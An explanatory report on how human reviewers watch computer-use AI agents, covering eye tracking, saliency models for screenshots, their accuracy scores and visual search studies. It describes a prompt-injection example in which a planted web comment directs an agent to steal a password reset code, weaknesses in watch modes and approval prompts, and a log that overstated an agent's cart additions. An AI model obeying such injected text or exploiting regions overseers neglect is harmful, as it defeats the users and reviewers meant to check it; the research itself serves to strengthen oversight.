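# Where human reviewers look on a computer-use agent's screen, and the risk from regions they neglect

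## What a reviewer sees, and what it means to miss something

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Several companies offer such agents for shopping, booking and office work. The agents make mistakes, and strangers can plant misleading material on the pages agents visit. The companies therefore ask a human reviewer to watch the agent live, approve its actions or check its record afterwards. Review works only if the reviewer looks at the right part of the screen, and people leave much of most screens unread.

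For example, a user asks an agent to order bin bags. Half of the window shows a text panel listing the agent's steps, and the other half shows the live page, where the agent moves the cursor. The agent picks a product, fills in the address and reaches the checkout. A small, pre-ticked box near the right-hand edge of the page, labelled in grey text, lets the shop pass the customer's details to other companies. The user reads the latest step in the panel, glances at the cursor, checks the total and approves the order with the box still ticked.

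The scene is invented, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set up something close to it in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They made sample shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative feature, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an agent that OpenAI has since withdrawn, with the agent's plan in text beside the page. Supervisors avoided one of the features, a pre-selected consent setting, more often than people working alone (80% against 33%, though each figure comes from only about ten people). The user at the checkout is therefore not typical, but some supervisors did leave the setting selected.

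The ticked box is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Prompt injection targets the agent instead. Someone places text or images in content the agent reads, intending to make it follow their instructions. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example in which a user wants a restaurant for a group dinner, and a malicious comment on a web page directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site. If the comment is visible at all, the reviewer is in the same position as with the box, because someone else wrote it and chose where on the page to put it.

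### The agent's cycle

The agent works from still pictures. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a cycle in which the user's software sends the model a task and the model requests a screenshot. The model uses the screenshot to choose an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing text. The software performs the action and returns the result, often with a new screenshot, and the model chooses its next action. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle.

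Current models can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot, which the software runs in order before the model gets another picture. Anthropic warns developers that such a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn, so any human check has to come before each action. A reviewer who relies only on the screenshots afterwards may have no picture of the page in the middle of a batch. Developers also have to shrink large screenshots before sending them, and the model has a zoom action for text it cannot make out. If the software keeps only the shrunken copies, the reviewer may be unable to read the small print.

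The agent never touched the ticked box, so a list of clicks and keystrokes has no entry for it, and a reviewer with only that list could not know that the box existed. When Tang and colleagues tested agents without supervision, two of the models noted a pre-selected box in their reasoning and left it as it was, one of them because the box was already checked and needed no interaction.

### Three review jobs

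Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. Monitoring and review both depend on looking at what the agent does or did, as does approving single actions, which users of consumer products are routinely expected to do.

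In watch mode, the reviewer sees the agent's screen as it works and can stop it. The display is usually split, as in the checkout, with text on one side and the page on the other. In the ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI, the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. Microsoft's Cowork agent adds short progress labels to the conversation, such as "Filling expense details". People who run several agents see less of each one's work. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reports that five of its 14 study participants split their main screen among two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that fine detail was easy to miss.

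A reviewer has to watch for the whole task, but can see each view of the page only until the agent's next action changes it. Eight of the supervisors in the study by Tang and colleagues said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a watch mode for sensitive settings, such as a logged-in email or bank account, in which the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This mode checked only that the user was present, so a user could satisfy it while looking at nothing except the text panel. OpenAI has since retired that agent. Its replacement, a browser that runs on a remote computer, keeps working after the user closes the laptop, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

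**Approving single actions.** An approval prompt asks the reviewer to allow or refuse one proposed action. It is usually a sentence or a card in the conversation with a few buttons, and the page itself may be in another panel or out of sight. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks in chat before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a booking or a payment. The Claude extension for the Chrome browser can ask before every action, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out, and the reviewer then allows everything on that website, allows this one action, or denies it. In the version of the side panel that Anthropic is now rolling out, though, the default is an automatic mode: Claude runs a safety check on each action and pauses for the user only when needed. (Claude in Chrome may not make purchases in any mode, so the bin bags would have to come from another agent.)

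The reviewer has time here because the agent waits for an answer. The weak point is what the prompt contains. OpenAI advises developers that a confirmation request should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. At the checkout, a prompt that met this standard would include the bags and the price. It would include the ticked box only if the agent had treated the box as a risk, in which case the agent might well have unticked it already.

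**Checking a record afterwards.** In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's finished runs in Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for a web-browsing agent. The interface records each run as a long text trace containing the task, the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions. A second panel shows screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action brings up the matching one. Reviewers can take as long as they like. Twelve people judged whether runs had reached the right answer, using one of three summary designs along with the full trace. They took between six and a half and nearly nine minutes per task on average, including time spent thinking aloud.

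Reviewers spend part of those minutes reading text, which can be wrong. In an earlier session with the same system, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two new ones. Products also differ in how much of a record they keep. According to OpenAI, the retired ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted them, but the compliance logs for business customers included the conversation without the individual actions on the virtual computer.

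### What the eye takes in

Human vision is sharp only in a small central area about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. The eye makes up for this by jumping from place to place and pausing. Each pause, called a fixation, usually lasts a few tenths of a second. The eye takes in detail during fixations and very little during the jumps.

On a 24-inch monitor 60 centimetres away, the area a person sees sharply is a circle about two centimetres wide, or about 1/450 of the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded averages of about 147 to 167 fixations a minute among people working with a coding agent. At that rate, covering one screen with fixations laid side by side would take around three minutes. People don't read pages that way, and a working agent would normally have changed the page well before then.

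The rest of the visual field registers movement, colour and large shapes, and it helps to steer the eyes' next jump, but it is too coarse for reading small print. If the user's eyes rest on the order total and the ticked box is 20 centimetres away, the box lies about 18 degrees from the centre of gaze, where vision is perhaps a tenth as fine. The label would need letters nearly a centimetre tall to be legible there. Reviewers will therefore usually miss small text in a neglected region, which is a part of the screen that they seldom or never fixate.

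An eye tracker records where fixations fall. Most models shine infrared light at the eye and film the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The person first looks at a few known points so that the software can match eye positions to places in view. The software then estimates a gaze point many times a second and groups points that stay close together into fixations. Researchers can use these to draw a heat map or to calculate coverage, which is the share of the relevant screen or record that the reviewer has fixated. Even in good conditions, the estimated gaze point is commonly off by half a degree to a degree. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, that is an error of up to a centimetre, which is enough for the tracker to place a fixation on a line of text when the reviewer was looking at the tick box below it.

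The larger limit is that an eye tracker records only where the eyes point, not how the person interprets what is there. People can attend to something slightly away from where they are looking, and they can stare at a sentence while thinking about something else.

A study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives reason to doubt that how often a reviewer's eyes move shows how alert they are. The 36 participants wore gaze-tracking glasses while an agent wrote code for them, some of it with a defect that passed every automatic check. Across all attempts, participants made fewer fixations a minute when they resolved the defect than when they did not (147 against 167). But among the 16 participants who resolved one such defect and missed another, the pattern reversed, with about seven more fixations a minute on the successful task. The researchers concluded that gaze dynamics were not a reliable marker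 on their own. Time spent on the task was a much better guide. The gaze measures count eye movements without regard to what participants looked at, so a map of fixations might have done better.

### Three ways to miss the box

The user at the checkout could have missed the box in three ways. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains the names that researchers use for them when studying how doctors read medical images. In a search error, the viewer never looks directly at the item. In a recognition error, the viewer looks at it briefly and moves on, with no sign of having noticed anything of interest. In a decision error, the viewer sees the item for what it is but judges it harmless. A user at the checkout would make a decision error by reading the line about sharing details and supposing that every shop does this.

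The terms "search error", "recognition error" and "decision error" go back to work by Kundel and Nodine on radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they classified each missed nodule by how long the radiologist had fixated within 2.8 degrees of it. They counted a miss as a search error if the radiologist never fixated on the nodule, a recognition error if the fixation lasted less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it lasted longer. Search errors made up only about 30% of the misses.

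The 600-millisecond cut-off is crude. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects that a single cut-off may put errors in the wrong class, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Web pages surely vary at least as much. A large red warning takes an instant to grasp, while a reviewer can look at a consent line with a double negative for several seconds and still misunderstand it. Eye tracking is therefore good evidence that a reviewer never looked at something, which makes low coverage a warning. But it is weak evidence about whether a reviewer who did look failed to understand what they saw or dismissed it, so high coverage does not show that the review was sound.

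Some search errors occur because the item was never in front of the reviewer, regardless of where they looked on the page. It may have been further down, in another tab, or on a page that appeared and disappeared between two stored screenshots. Two supervisors in the study by Tang and colleagues inspected only the tab that the agent had opened and missed manipulated alternatives in the other tabs.

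What could help depends on the type of error. A highlight around the box may help a reviewer who would never have looked there, but it does much less for one who reads the line and sees no harm in it. That reviewer would need to be told what the shop does with the details.

Two questions remain. The first is whether anyone can predict, before a review starts, which regions the reviewer will neglect. The obvious tool is a saliency model, a program that predicts how fixations will be spread over an image, but even a perfect one would help only with search errors. The second is whether a better review interface can reduce the neglect when someone else controls part of the screen. The company behind the agent designs the text panel and the approval prompt, but the shop designs the checkout page and can put the box wherever its customers look least.

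## How saliency models predict gaze on screenshots, and how accurate they are

A saliency model takes an image, such as a screenshot of the checkout page, and returns a map of the same size with a number at every point. A higher number means that people are more likely to look there. Designers usually view the map as a heat map over the screenshot. The parts with no colour matter most for finding neglected regions.

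*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) describes advertisers who consult saliency maps instead of a panel of shoppers, and social media platforms that have used them to crop billions of image previews. A company that makes agents could similarly use them to test a review screen without recruiting anyone.

### From contrast to learned features

The first saliency models measured how much each spot stands out from its surroundings, and needed no data on where people look. A well-known 1998 model by Laurent Itti and colleagues does this for brightness, colour and the orientation of edges. At each point it compares a small central patch with the wider area around it, at several sizes, and combines the differences into one map. A red button on a white page scores high, while a word in the middle of a grey paragraph scores low because everything around it looks much the same. Graph-Based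 Visual Saliency (GBVS), from 2006, starts from the same features but compares each place with the whole image.

Later models are neural networks that learn from examples of where people looked. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the image into many layers of features. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained to recognise objects in photographs, so its features can reflect faces and lettering as well as edges and colours. The second half, the decoder, turns those features into a saliency map. During training, software compares each map with a record of where people looked and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After thousands of images, the network has learned which features tend to attract the eye.

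Sirotkina tested what the maps of six saliency models depended on. The four trained networks had learned to rely mainly on distance from the centre of the frame, which has little to do with what is in the image. The maps of the two older models depended mainly on local differences in brightness.

Most of the early training data came from photographs, and much of it did not record gaze. SALICON, the largest collection, records crowd workers' mouse movements over blurred photographs. In *Predicting Visual Importance Across Graphic Design Types*, Fosco, Casser and colleagues (2020) trained their model, UMSI (Unified Model of Saliency and Importance), first on SALICON and then on webpages, mobile screens, advertisements, film posters and infographics, 160 of each. For each design, 25 to 30 people had painted over the parts they considered most important. UMSI's map of a webpage is therefore closer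 to what people say matters than to where they look. One branch of the network classifies the type of image, and the decoder uses this classification because people treat a film poster differently from a webpage.

### How researchers score a map

Researchers test a model by comparing its predicted map with one recorded from people. They show an image to a group of people, collect the fixations and blur each one into a spot, typically with a spread of about one degree of visual angle. The blur allows for tracker error and for the small area around each fixation that the eye sees sharply. They then add up the spots to make the recorded map.

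Researchers then calculate one or more standard scores. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight of them in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* They also calculated how some very simple predictions would score on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. Four of the scores come up repeatedly in work on interfaces.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a saliency map gives a higher value to a randomly chosen spot where somebody looked than to one where nobody did. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for calling a spot salient changes. Guessing gives 0.5 and the maximum is 1, but people look at different places, so the realistic ceiling is lower. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated it at 0.92 for their photographs. A blob in the middle of the image, the same for every photograph,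 scored 0.78, so an AUC of 0.78 is not impressive.

The correlation coefficient (CC) measures how closely the predicted and recorded maps rise and fall together. It is the covariance of their values divided by the product of their standard deviations. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated maps give about 0. The central blob scored 0.38, and one person's fixations, used to predict everyone else's, scored 0.53.

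Similarity (SIM) measures how much the predicted and recorded gaze maps overlap. Each map is scaled to add up to 1, and SIM is the sum of the smaller of the two values at every point. Identical maps score 1. A flat map still scored 0.33 on the photographs, so a SIM of 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds.

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much information is lost when the prediction is used in place of the recording, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. It is the sum over all points of *q* × log(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the predicted share at a point and *q* is the recorded share. The fraction becomes very large if the model predicts almost nothing at a place where people did look. Bylinskii and colleagues demonstrated this by setting a quarter of the busy points in the recorded maps to zero and using the altered maps as predictions. KL was then worse than for a flat map, although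 CC was still 0.85.

The choice of score even affects what a heat map looks like. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) derived seven maps from each of several models, one per score. Maps from different models for the same score looked more alike than maps from one model for different scores. A pale patch on a heat map may therefore reflect the score the developers were aiming for as much as a prediction that people will ignore the patch.

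### Where people look on interfaces

Photographs draw the eye to the middle, partly because photographers put their subjects there. Interfaces don't work that way. Jiang, Leiva and colleagues (2023), in *UEyes*, recorded 62 people looking at 1,980 screenshots on a desktop monitor, divided equally between webpages, desktop programs, mobile apps and posters. Each person viewed several hundred of them, for seven seconds each. The researchers asked people to look as they would in real life but gave them no task, which makes this free viewing. (People who are looking for something move their eyes differently, as the next section explains.)

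The upper-left quadrant attracted the most fixations on all four types of screen. On desktop programs, fixations were densest in two separate areas, one just above the centre and the other near the top-left corner. Viewers were more likely to fixate on text than on images, and more likely to fixate on images than on faces. *EyeFormer* (2024), which uses the same recordings, reports an average of 15.3 fixations per screenshot. If each fixation covers a circle two centimetres wide, a viewer saw less than 4% of the screen sharply in those seven seconds.

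An earlier study of mobile apps found a similar pattern. In *Understanding Visual Saliency in Mobile User Interfaces*, Leiva, Xue and colleagues (2020) recorded 30 people looking at 193 app screens for 3.5 seconds each, again without a task. The top-left quadrant got 43.3% of the fixations and the bottom-right got 13.1%. Leiva and colleagues think people start at the upper left because they have learned that designers put logos, headings and instructions there. The apps were in Chinese and most of the UEyes screens were in English. Both are written from left to right, so the pattern may not carry over to pages in Arabic or Hebrew.

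This suggests that the user at the checkout is less likely to look at a box near the right-hand edge, especially if it is low on the page. It is less clear whether the grey lettering matters. Both studies report that brighter colours did not attract significantly more fixations, but both relied on Bartlett's test, which compares how widely two sets of values are spread. The colours that people looked at could be brighter on average without the test detecting it, so the shop may still gain by printing the label in grey.

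### What retraining on interfaces changed

Jiang and colleagues used 1,872 of their screenshots to train models and kept the other 108 for testing. These are some of their results:

| Model | AUC | CC | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBVS (contrast only, no training) | 0.756 | 0.314 | 0.513 | 3.916 |
| UMSI as released | 0.778 | 0.431 | 0.521 | 3.757 |
| UMSI retrained on UEyes | 0.878 | 0.699 | 0.639 | 2.676 |
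| UMSI++ (retrained with extra training goals) | 0.905 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 1.166 |

The released version of UMSI predicted gaze barely better than GBVS. Retraining it on recorded gaze raised its AUC from 0.778 to 0.878. This means that, given one spot people looked at and one they didn't, the model ranked the wrong spot higher about 22% of the time before retraining and about 12% after.

Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to reducing over-detection in the original UMSI, which gave high values to nearly every image and block of text on the screen. That makes sense for a model trained on areas that people had painted over as important. But a viewer with seven seconds and 15 fixations looks at only some of those areas. If a whole paragraph has high values, the map can't rank the line that people read above the lines they skipped, which lowers AUC. The retrained version has high values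 in fewer places.

Some of the gain may come from location alone. The retrained models more closely matched the tendency to look at the upper left, and a network can raise its scores by learning only that tendency. Scoring a fixed map that is always brightest at the upper left would help test this, much as Bylinskii and colleagues did with their central blob, but the published table of scores doesn't include such a map.

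Sirotkina ran a check of this sort on 83 news images that 2,993 American adults viewed at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. A fixed central blob got an AUC of 0.715, and the best of the six models got 0.692. On a score that corrected for the general tendency to look towards the centre, the trained networks beat the blob by 0.03 to 0.04 and did nearly as well as a map built from the gaze of 256 other people viewing the same image. The networks were close to the limit of how well gaze could be predicted from the image, but that limit was low. Webcams are imprecise, though the blob kept its lead on the uncorrected score among the tenth of viewers with the most precise recordings. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, in which the models added some predictive value beyond a central blob, but less than their raw scores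 suggested.

Models also lose accuracy on types of screen that were missing from their training. UMSI++ got an AUC of 0.890 on desktop programs after training on all four types, but 0.803 after training on mobile apps alone. *Predicting Visual Attention in Graphic Design Documents* (2024) describes a model that got a CC of 0.883 on app screens from the mobile study after training on other screens from the same collection, but 0.621 after training on webpages instead. An agent's review window, with a running log beside a shrunken live page, is another type of screen. Until somebody records where people look in such windows, it would be optimistic to expect UMSI++ to do as well on them as it did on its own test set.

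Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when they share a dataset. In *SUM*, Hosseini, Kazerouni and colleagues (2024) built a single model for photographs, shopping images and interfaces. It got a CC of 0.731 on UEyes, compared with 0.670 for UMSI++, which they trained themselves. The original paper reported 0.833 for UMSI++, and the gap between the two UMSI++ scores is larger than the new model's improvement. The two papers used different sets of test screenshots and may also have calculated the scores differently. The mobile study reports an AUC of 0.223 for the 1998 model, far worse than guessing, along with a slightly positive correlation, which suggests that it computed AUC in an unusual way.

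A reviewer in watch mode may have only two seconds with a page, so it would help to know the order in which people look at things. Models that predict this order are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues judged even their best predicted paths inaccurate compared with the recorded ones. *Impact of Design Decisions in Scanpath Modeling* (Emami, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that scores changed noticeably with small changes to settings such as the size of the input image and how large an area the model rules out around each place it has already visited.

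### Asking a general-purpose model

In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) tried to predict gaze without the training. In April 2026 they gave the UEyes screenshots to nine vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They asked each model for 30 to 50 points where people would look and a strength for each point, then blurred the points into a map. They compared the map with where people had looked in the first second, the first three seconds and the full seven seconds.

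OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best over seven seconds, with a CC of 0.408, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.344. Both scored lower over the first second, when Claude Opus 4.6 (0.227) was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 (0.217). A CC of 0.408 is about what UMSI got before retraining and half what UMSI++ got, although the UMSI and UMSI++ scores come from the 108 test screenshots rather than the full set. GPT-5.4's highest score was on desktop programs (0.506), the hardest type for the trained models.

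Song and colleagues conclude that these models approximate how people explore a page over several seconds, but not where the eyes land first. Part of the difference may come from their method, because they used a single prompt and compared each answer with all three recordings. An answer with thirty to fifty points scattered over a page will tend to look more like seven seconds of viewing than like one second, in which a person makes two or three fixations. Song and colleagues suggest trying a prompt that asks about the first second.

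UI-TARS 1.5, which ByteDance built to operate interfaces, came last with a CC of 0.086, and on mobile screens it had no correlation with human gaze. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that operating an interface and predicting where people look are different abilities. They are probably right, which is a problem for agent companies, because the model that runs the agent would be the most convenient way to guess what the user has overlooked. However, part of the gap could come from the answer format. UI-TARS had a SIM of 0.142, well below what a flat map got on photographs. A model that normally outputs one click position at a time may well cluster its points in a few places, which would lower its scores.

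The larger companies have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them. The closest recent result is for photographs, not screenshots. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that maps from Gemma, Google's open model, had an average correlation of 0.43 with people's gaze in free viewing and 0.70 when people were searching for an object. The free-viewing figure is close to GPT-5.4's on screenshots, though the two studies used different images and methods.

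### The least-viewed regions

All of these scores mainly measure how well a model finds where people look, so a model can score well even when it is badly wrong about the regions a reviewer neglects.

Suppose a model predicts how fixations will be split among four equal regions of the checkout page, and an eye tracker then records where people look. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Region | Predicted share | Recorded share |
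|---|---|---|
| Order summary and total | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Delivery address | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product picture | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Strip with the ticked box | 0.05 | 0.01 |

SIM is the sum of the smaller value in each row, 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.95. CC is above 0.99 and KL is about 0.03. AUC depends only on the order of the regions, which the prediction gets right, so its AUC is the same as a perfect prediction's. The model is excellent by all four scores, but it predicts five times the actual share of gaze for the strip with the ticked box.

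That error matters in a review because a company that trusted the model would believe that about half its reviewers look at the strip, when only about one in seven does. These estimates assume that each person makes 15 fixations and that each fixation is an independent draw from these shares. With a share of 0.05, about 54% of people would look at the strip at least once, but with a share of 0.01, only 14% would. Real fixations cluster, so the estimates are rough.

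SIM and CC barely register the problem because the error is small in absolute terms. The model is off by 0.04 on the strip and by 0.05 on the order summary, where the error does no harm. KL multiplies each region's term by the recorded share, so a region with 1% of the fixations hardly counts. KL rises steeply when a model predicts no attention where people do look, but that mistake is safer here. It might lead a designer to add an unnecessary warning, whereas overstating attention leaves a gap that nobody knows about and that a hostile party could use, as a later section discusses. These models tend to overstate attention. Jiang and colleagues found that false positives were the main kind of error in every model they tested, including their own.

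Training probably does little to make UMSI++ more accurate in regions people rarely look at, because it optimizes KL, CC, SIM and a related score, which improve only slightly when predictions for those regions get better.

A designer can sensibly use the order of regions in a saliency map alone, treating the lowest-ranked ones with suspicion. The model here correctly ranked the strip last, but high standard scores are weak evidence that a model has the bottom of the order right. If it had swapped the last two regions, giving 0.15 to the strip and 0.05 to the picture, SIM would still be 0.86 and CC would still be 0.90. AUC, calculated against spots drawn evenly from the whole page, would fall slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69.

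A single map also represents all viewers, even though they look at screens differently. Some UEyes participants told Jiang and colleagues that they start with the images on a screen, while others start with the text or titles. Viewers also differ in pace. In museum recordings that Sirotkina analysed, visitors over 75 held each fixation 23% longer than visitors aged 19 to 34 and made 17% fewer fixations, so they covered less of each picture. When Sirotkina simulated viewing limited to 1.7 seconds per image, the slower groups reached 8 to 17% fewer of the five places that the map ranked highest. If slower viewers miss some of the top-ranked places, they are unlikely to reach the bottom-ranked ones.

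The recordings contain few fixations in the regions people rarely look at. The UEyes dataset has 554 recordings spread over 55 blocks of screenshots, so about ten people viewed each screenshot and made roughly 150 fixations between them. A region with a true share of 1% would get one or two of those, and quite often none. Blurring adds further error because it spreads each fixation into its surroundings. A tick box one centimetre from a heavily viewed line of text is credited on the map with attention that went to the text. To find out whether a model can identify neglected regions, researchers would need far more viewers per screen and a simpler score, such as the number of people who never looked at the tenth of the screen that the model ranks lowest.

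## How looking for something changes where people look

Jiang and colleagues trained their interface models on the gaze of people who had nothing to find. A reviewer looks at the same kind of page with questions in mind, such as whether the agent picked the right bags and whether the total is correct, and those questions change which parts of the page are worth looking at.

Where people look next depends mostly on how much an item stands out from its surroundings, which the early saliency models calculate, and on what the person is looking for. Yuan and Li (2020) explain in *Modeling Human Visual Search Performance on Realistic Webpages* that people who know a target's colour, shape or size are more likely to look at anything that shares those features, and people who know its location can look straight at it. Someone who wants a "Place order" button will tend to look at large coloured rectangles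 and skip the paragraphs. Yuan and Li add that saliency models were never meant for this kind of search.

A free-viewing map of the checkout page is the same whatever the user is looking for, so it could overestimate or underestimate how much attention the strip with the ticked box gets. A user who only wants to check the price has even less reason than a casual viewer to look at the strip, while one looking for pre-ticked boxes would probably go from one small square to the next and reach the ticked box within seconds.

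### Ten thousand searches on real screens

Until recently, most evidence about visual search came from grids of symbols and photographs of scenes. For *Understanding visual search in graphical user interfaces* (2025), Putkonen, Jiang and colleagues recorded 84 people searching 900 real mobile, desktop and web screens. In each trial, the person saw a text or image cue describing the target, then a fixation cross, then the screenshot. On some trials, the target wasn't on the screen. The dataset, VSGUI10K, contains 10,282 trials. Of the 84 participants, 71 were 30 or under, so the dataset may not represent slower viewers well.

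The researchers used statistical models to estimate how much each feature of a trial changed the search time. The screen's visual complexity had some effect, but less than the type of interface, the type of cue and whether the target was present. According to a later summary by several members of the same group, search time depended strongly on how cluttered a screen was, rather than on how many elements it contained.

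The effect of a missing target is the most relevant to review, because most pages that an agent visits have nothing wrong with them. A reviewer is therefore usually looking for something that isn't there, and nothing on the page shows when it is safe to stop. Tidying up the review window would not remove this difficulty.

Putkonen and colleagues also compared search with free viewing and concluded that the two are distinctly different tasks. They appear to have taken the free-viewing data from UEyes, so some of the difference in where people looked may come from comparing two groups of viewers. The comparison is still the most direct evidence that a map trained on free viewing can mislead a designer about where people look when they search a screen.

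### Guess, scan, confirm

Putkonen and colleagues divide a typical search into three stages, which they call Guess-Scan-Confirm. Suppose someone has told the user at the checkout to find the box about sharing details with other companies.

Users start a search by guessing where the target is. In their first few fixations, they often look at the top-left corner of the screen, possibly because the target, or something that helps to find it, is often there. At the checkout, that corner probably holds the shop's logo and a heading. People viewing a screen freely, with no target to find, favour the same corner, so a free-viewing map may be a fair guide to where people look at the start of a search.

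A user who is looking for something scans more selectively, following the layout of the page and the features of the target. Someone looking for a checkbox, for example, would move down the form and pause at small squares with text beside them, while passing over the product picture. A free-viewing map is much less useful in this case because it doesn't account for what the user wants.

Finally, the user has to confirm that the item is the right one, or that no target is visible. Checking an item takes a few fixations on its label. Confirming that no target is visible is harder, because the user has to decide when they have checked enough of the page and may stop too early.

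Research on photographs suggests a similar shift over time. In *Salience bias during visual search in natural scenes*, Gu and Gardner (2026) fitted a model in which each fixation comes from either a map of what stands out or a map of what resembles the target. Searchers were at first biased towards what stood out, and became more likely to stay with the target map as the search went on. The early bias can be useful, because salient features alone led to the target more often than chance in natural scenes, but searchers did worse when salience and the target's features pointed to different places.

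An older result conflicts with this. In *Searching in the dark*, Henderson, Malcolm and Schandl (2009) had people search photographs for objects that didn't stand out but were in sensible places. From the first fixation, they were much more likely to look at the targets than at the salient regions. The placement of the objects may explain the disagreement, since people who know where an object belongs have less need to be guided by contrast. *Why are the batteries in the microwave?* cites several studies in which search was slower and less accurate when the target was somewhere it didn't belong.

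Web pages have conventions about where things appear, too. A user who wants to check the consent settings will probably look near the order button, which would be the wrong place if the consent box were at the right-hand edge.

### Predicting the path of a search

*SeekUI* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the path of a searcher's gaze on a screenshot. The model takes the screenshot, its dimensions and the text on the target, such as "English (United States)" in a language menu. It produces a short written explanation of how a person would search, followed by a list of coordinates, one for each fixation.

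Training started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model produced gaze paths that either ran mechanically from top left to bottom right or bunched up in the centre. The first stage taught it to reproduce recorded paths from VSGUI10K along with explanations of them. In the second stage, the model made four attempts at each search, software scored each attempt against a person's path, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

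The score, ScanMatch, measures whether two paths visit similar places in a similar order. The software lines up the two lists of fixations. It can pair a fixation from one list with a fixation from the other, which earns more the closer together they are, or it can skip a fixation at a cost of 1. It finds the line-up with the highest total, *D*, and divides by the length of the longer list:

score = *D* / max(*n*, *m*)

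Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of fixations in the two paths. Suppose a person made five fixations, and the model predicted four exactly and in the right order but left one out. If each exact match adds 1 and the omission subtracts 1, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 and the score is 3/5 = 0.6, compared with 1 for identical paths.

On test searches, SeekUI's ScanMatch score was 47% higher than the best competing model's. SeekUI also more than doubled the best competitor's score for how high the predicted map's values were where people looked. The gains held on mobile, desktop and web screens, and SeekUI's predicted gaze paths reproduced the Guess-Scan-Confirm pattern.

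The comparison has some weaknesses. No earlier model was designed for this task, so Guo and colleagues adapted three others and trained them on the same data. One was EyeFormer, a free-viewing model for interfaces. They describe replacing its image encoder with an encoding of the target's text. Taken literally, that would leave the model with no visual input from the screen, so beating it would show little. The dataset is also small. Guo and colleagues kept only searches with text cues, which left 1,616 recorded paths on 730 screenshots, and they set aside 250 of the paths for testing. They describe splitting the data at random, so some test screenshots may also have appeared in training with a different target.

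The written explanations are less trustworthy than the paths because nobody asked the participants why they looked where they did. A larger version of Qwen wrote the training explanations after seeing each path drawn on the screenshot, so they are plausible guesses. In one example from the *Supplementary Material of SeekUI*, the target is a "Search" button and the path ends there, but the explanation ends with the user looking at an advertising banner.

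SeekUI could still help a company that makes agents. If an approval prompt warned the user about a consent box, the company could give SeekUI the text of the box's label and see how far the predicted gaze travels before reaching the box. It could then move the warning or change the layout of its own panel and run the prediction again. Guo and colleagues demonstrate this kind of use for ordinary interface design.

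SeekUI needs the words on the target, and its prompt assumes that the target is on the screen. A reviewer who has had no warning doesn't know the words or whether there is a target at all. Even with the words, participants in this data found the target only 70% of the time, which Guo and colleagues attribute to lapses in attention, ambiguous cues and similar-looking items nearby. A reviewer who doesn't know the label's wording would presumably do worse.

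### Does the eye follow features or meaning?

Psychologists disagree about how much of people's gaze a saliency model can predict from visual features. If people look at things because of their meaning, its predictions could be wrong for the regions where meaning matters most, such as a line of consent text.

John Henderson's group at the University of California, Davis, argues that meaning guides where people look, and reviews the evidence in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019). To measure meaning, the group cuts a photograph into hundreds of overlapping circular patches and asks people to rate how informative or recognisable each one is on its own. Averaging and smoothing the ratings gives a "meaning map", which researchers can compare with recorded gaze as they would a saliency map. Meaning maps predicted gaze better than the contrast-based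 model GBVS, even when people were searching for brightness, a task in which meaning was no help.

GBVS is a weak opponent, though. Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks*, added stronger ones. They recorded 20 students looking freely at 36 photographs for seven seconds each, and calculated how well each map correlated with the students' fixations. These are the median correlations:

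| Map | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|
| DeepGaze II (deep network trained on fixations) | 0.83 |
| Meaning maps | 0.77 |
| AWS (simple features, no training on gaze) | 0.73 |
| ICF (simple features, trained on fixations) | 0.68 |
| GBVS | 0.62 |

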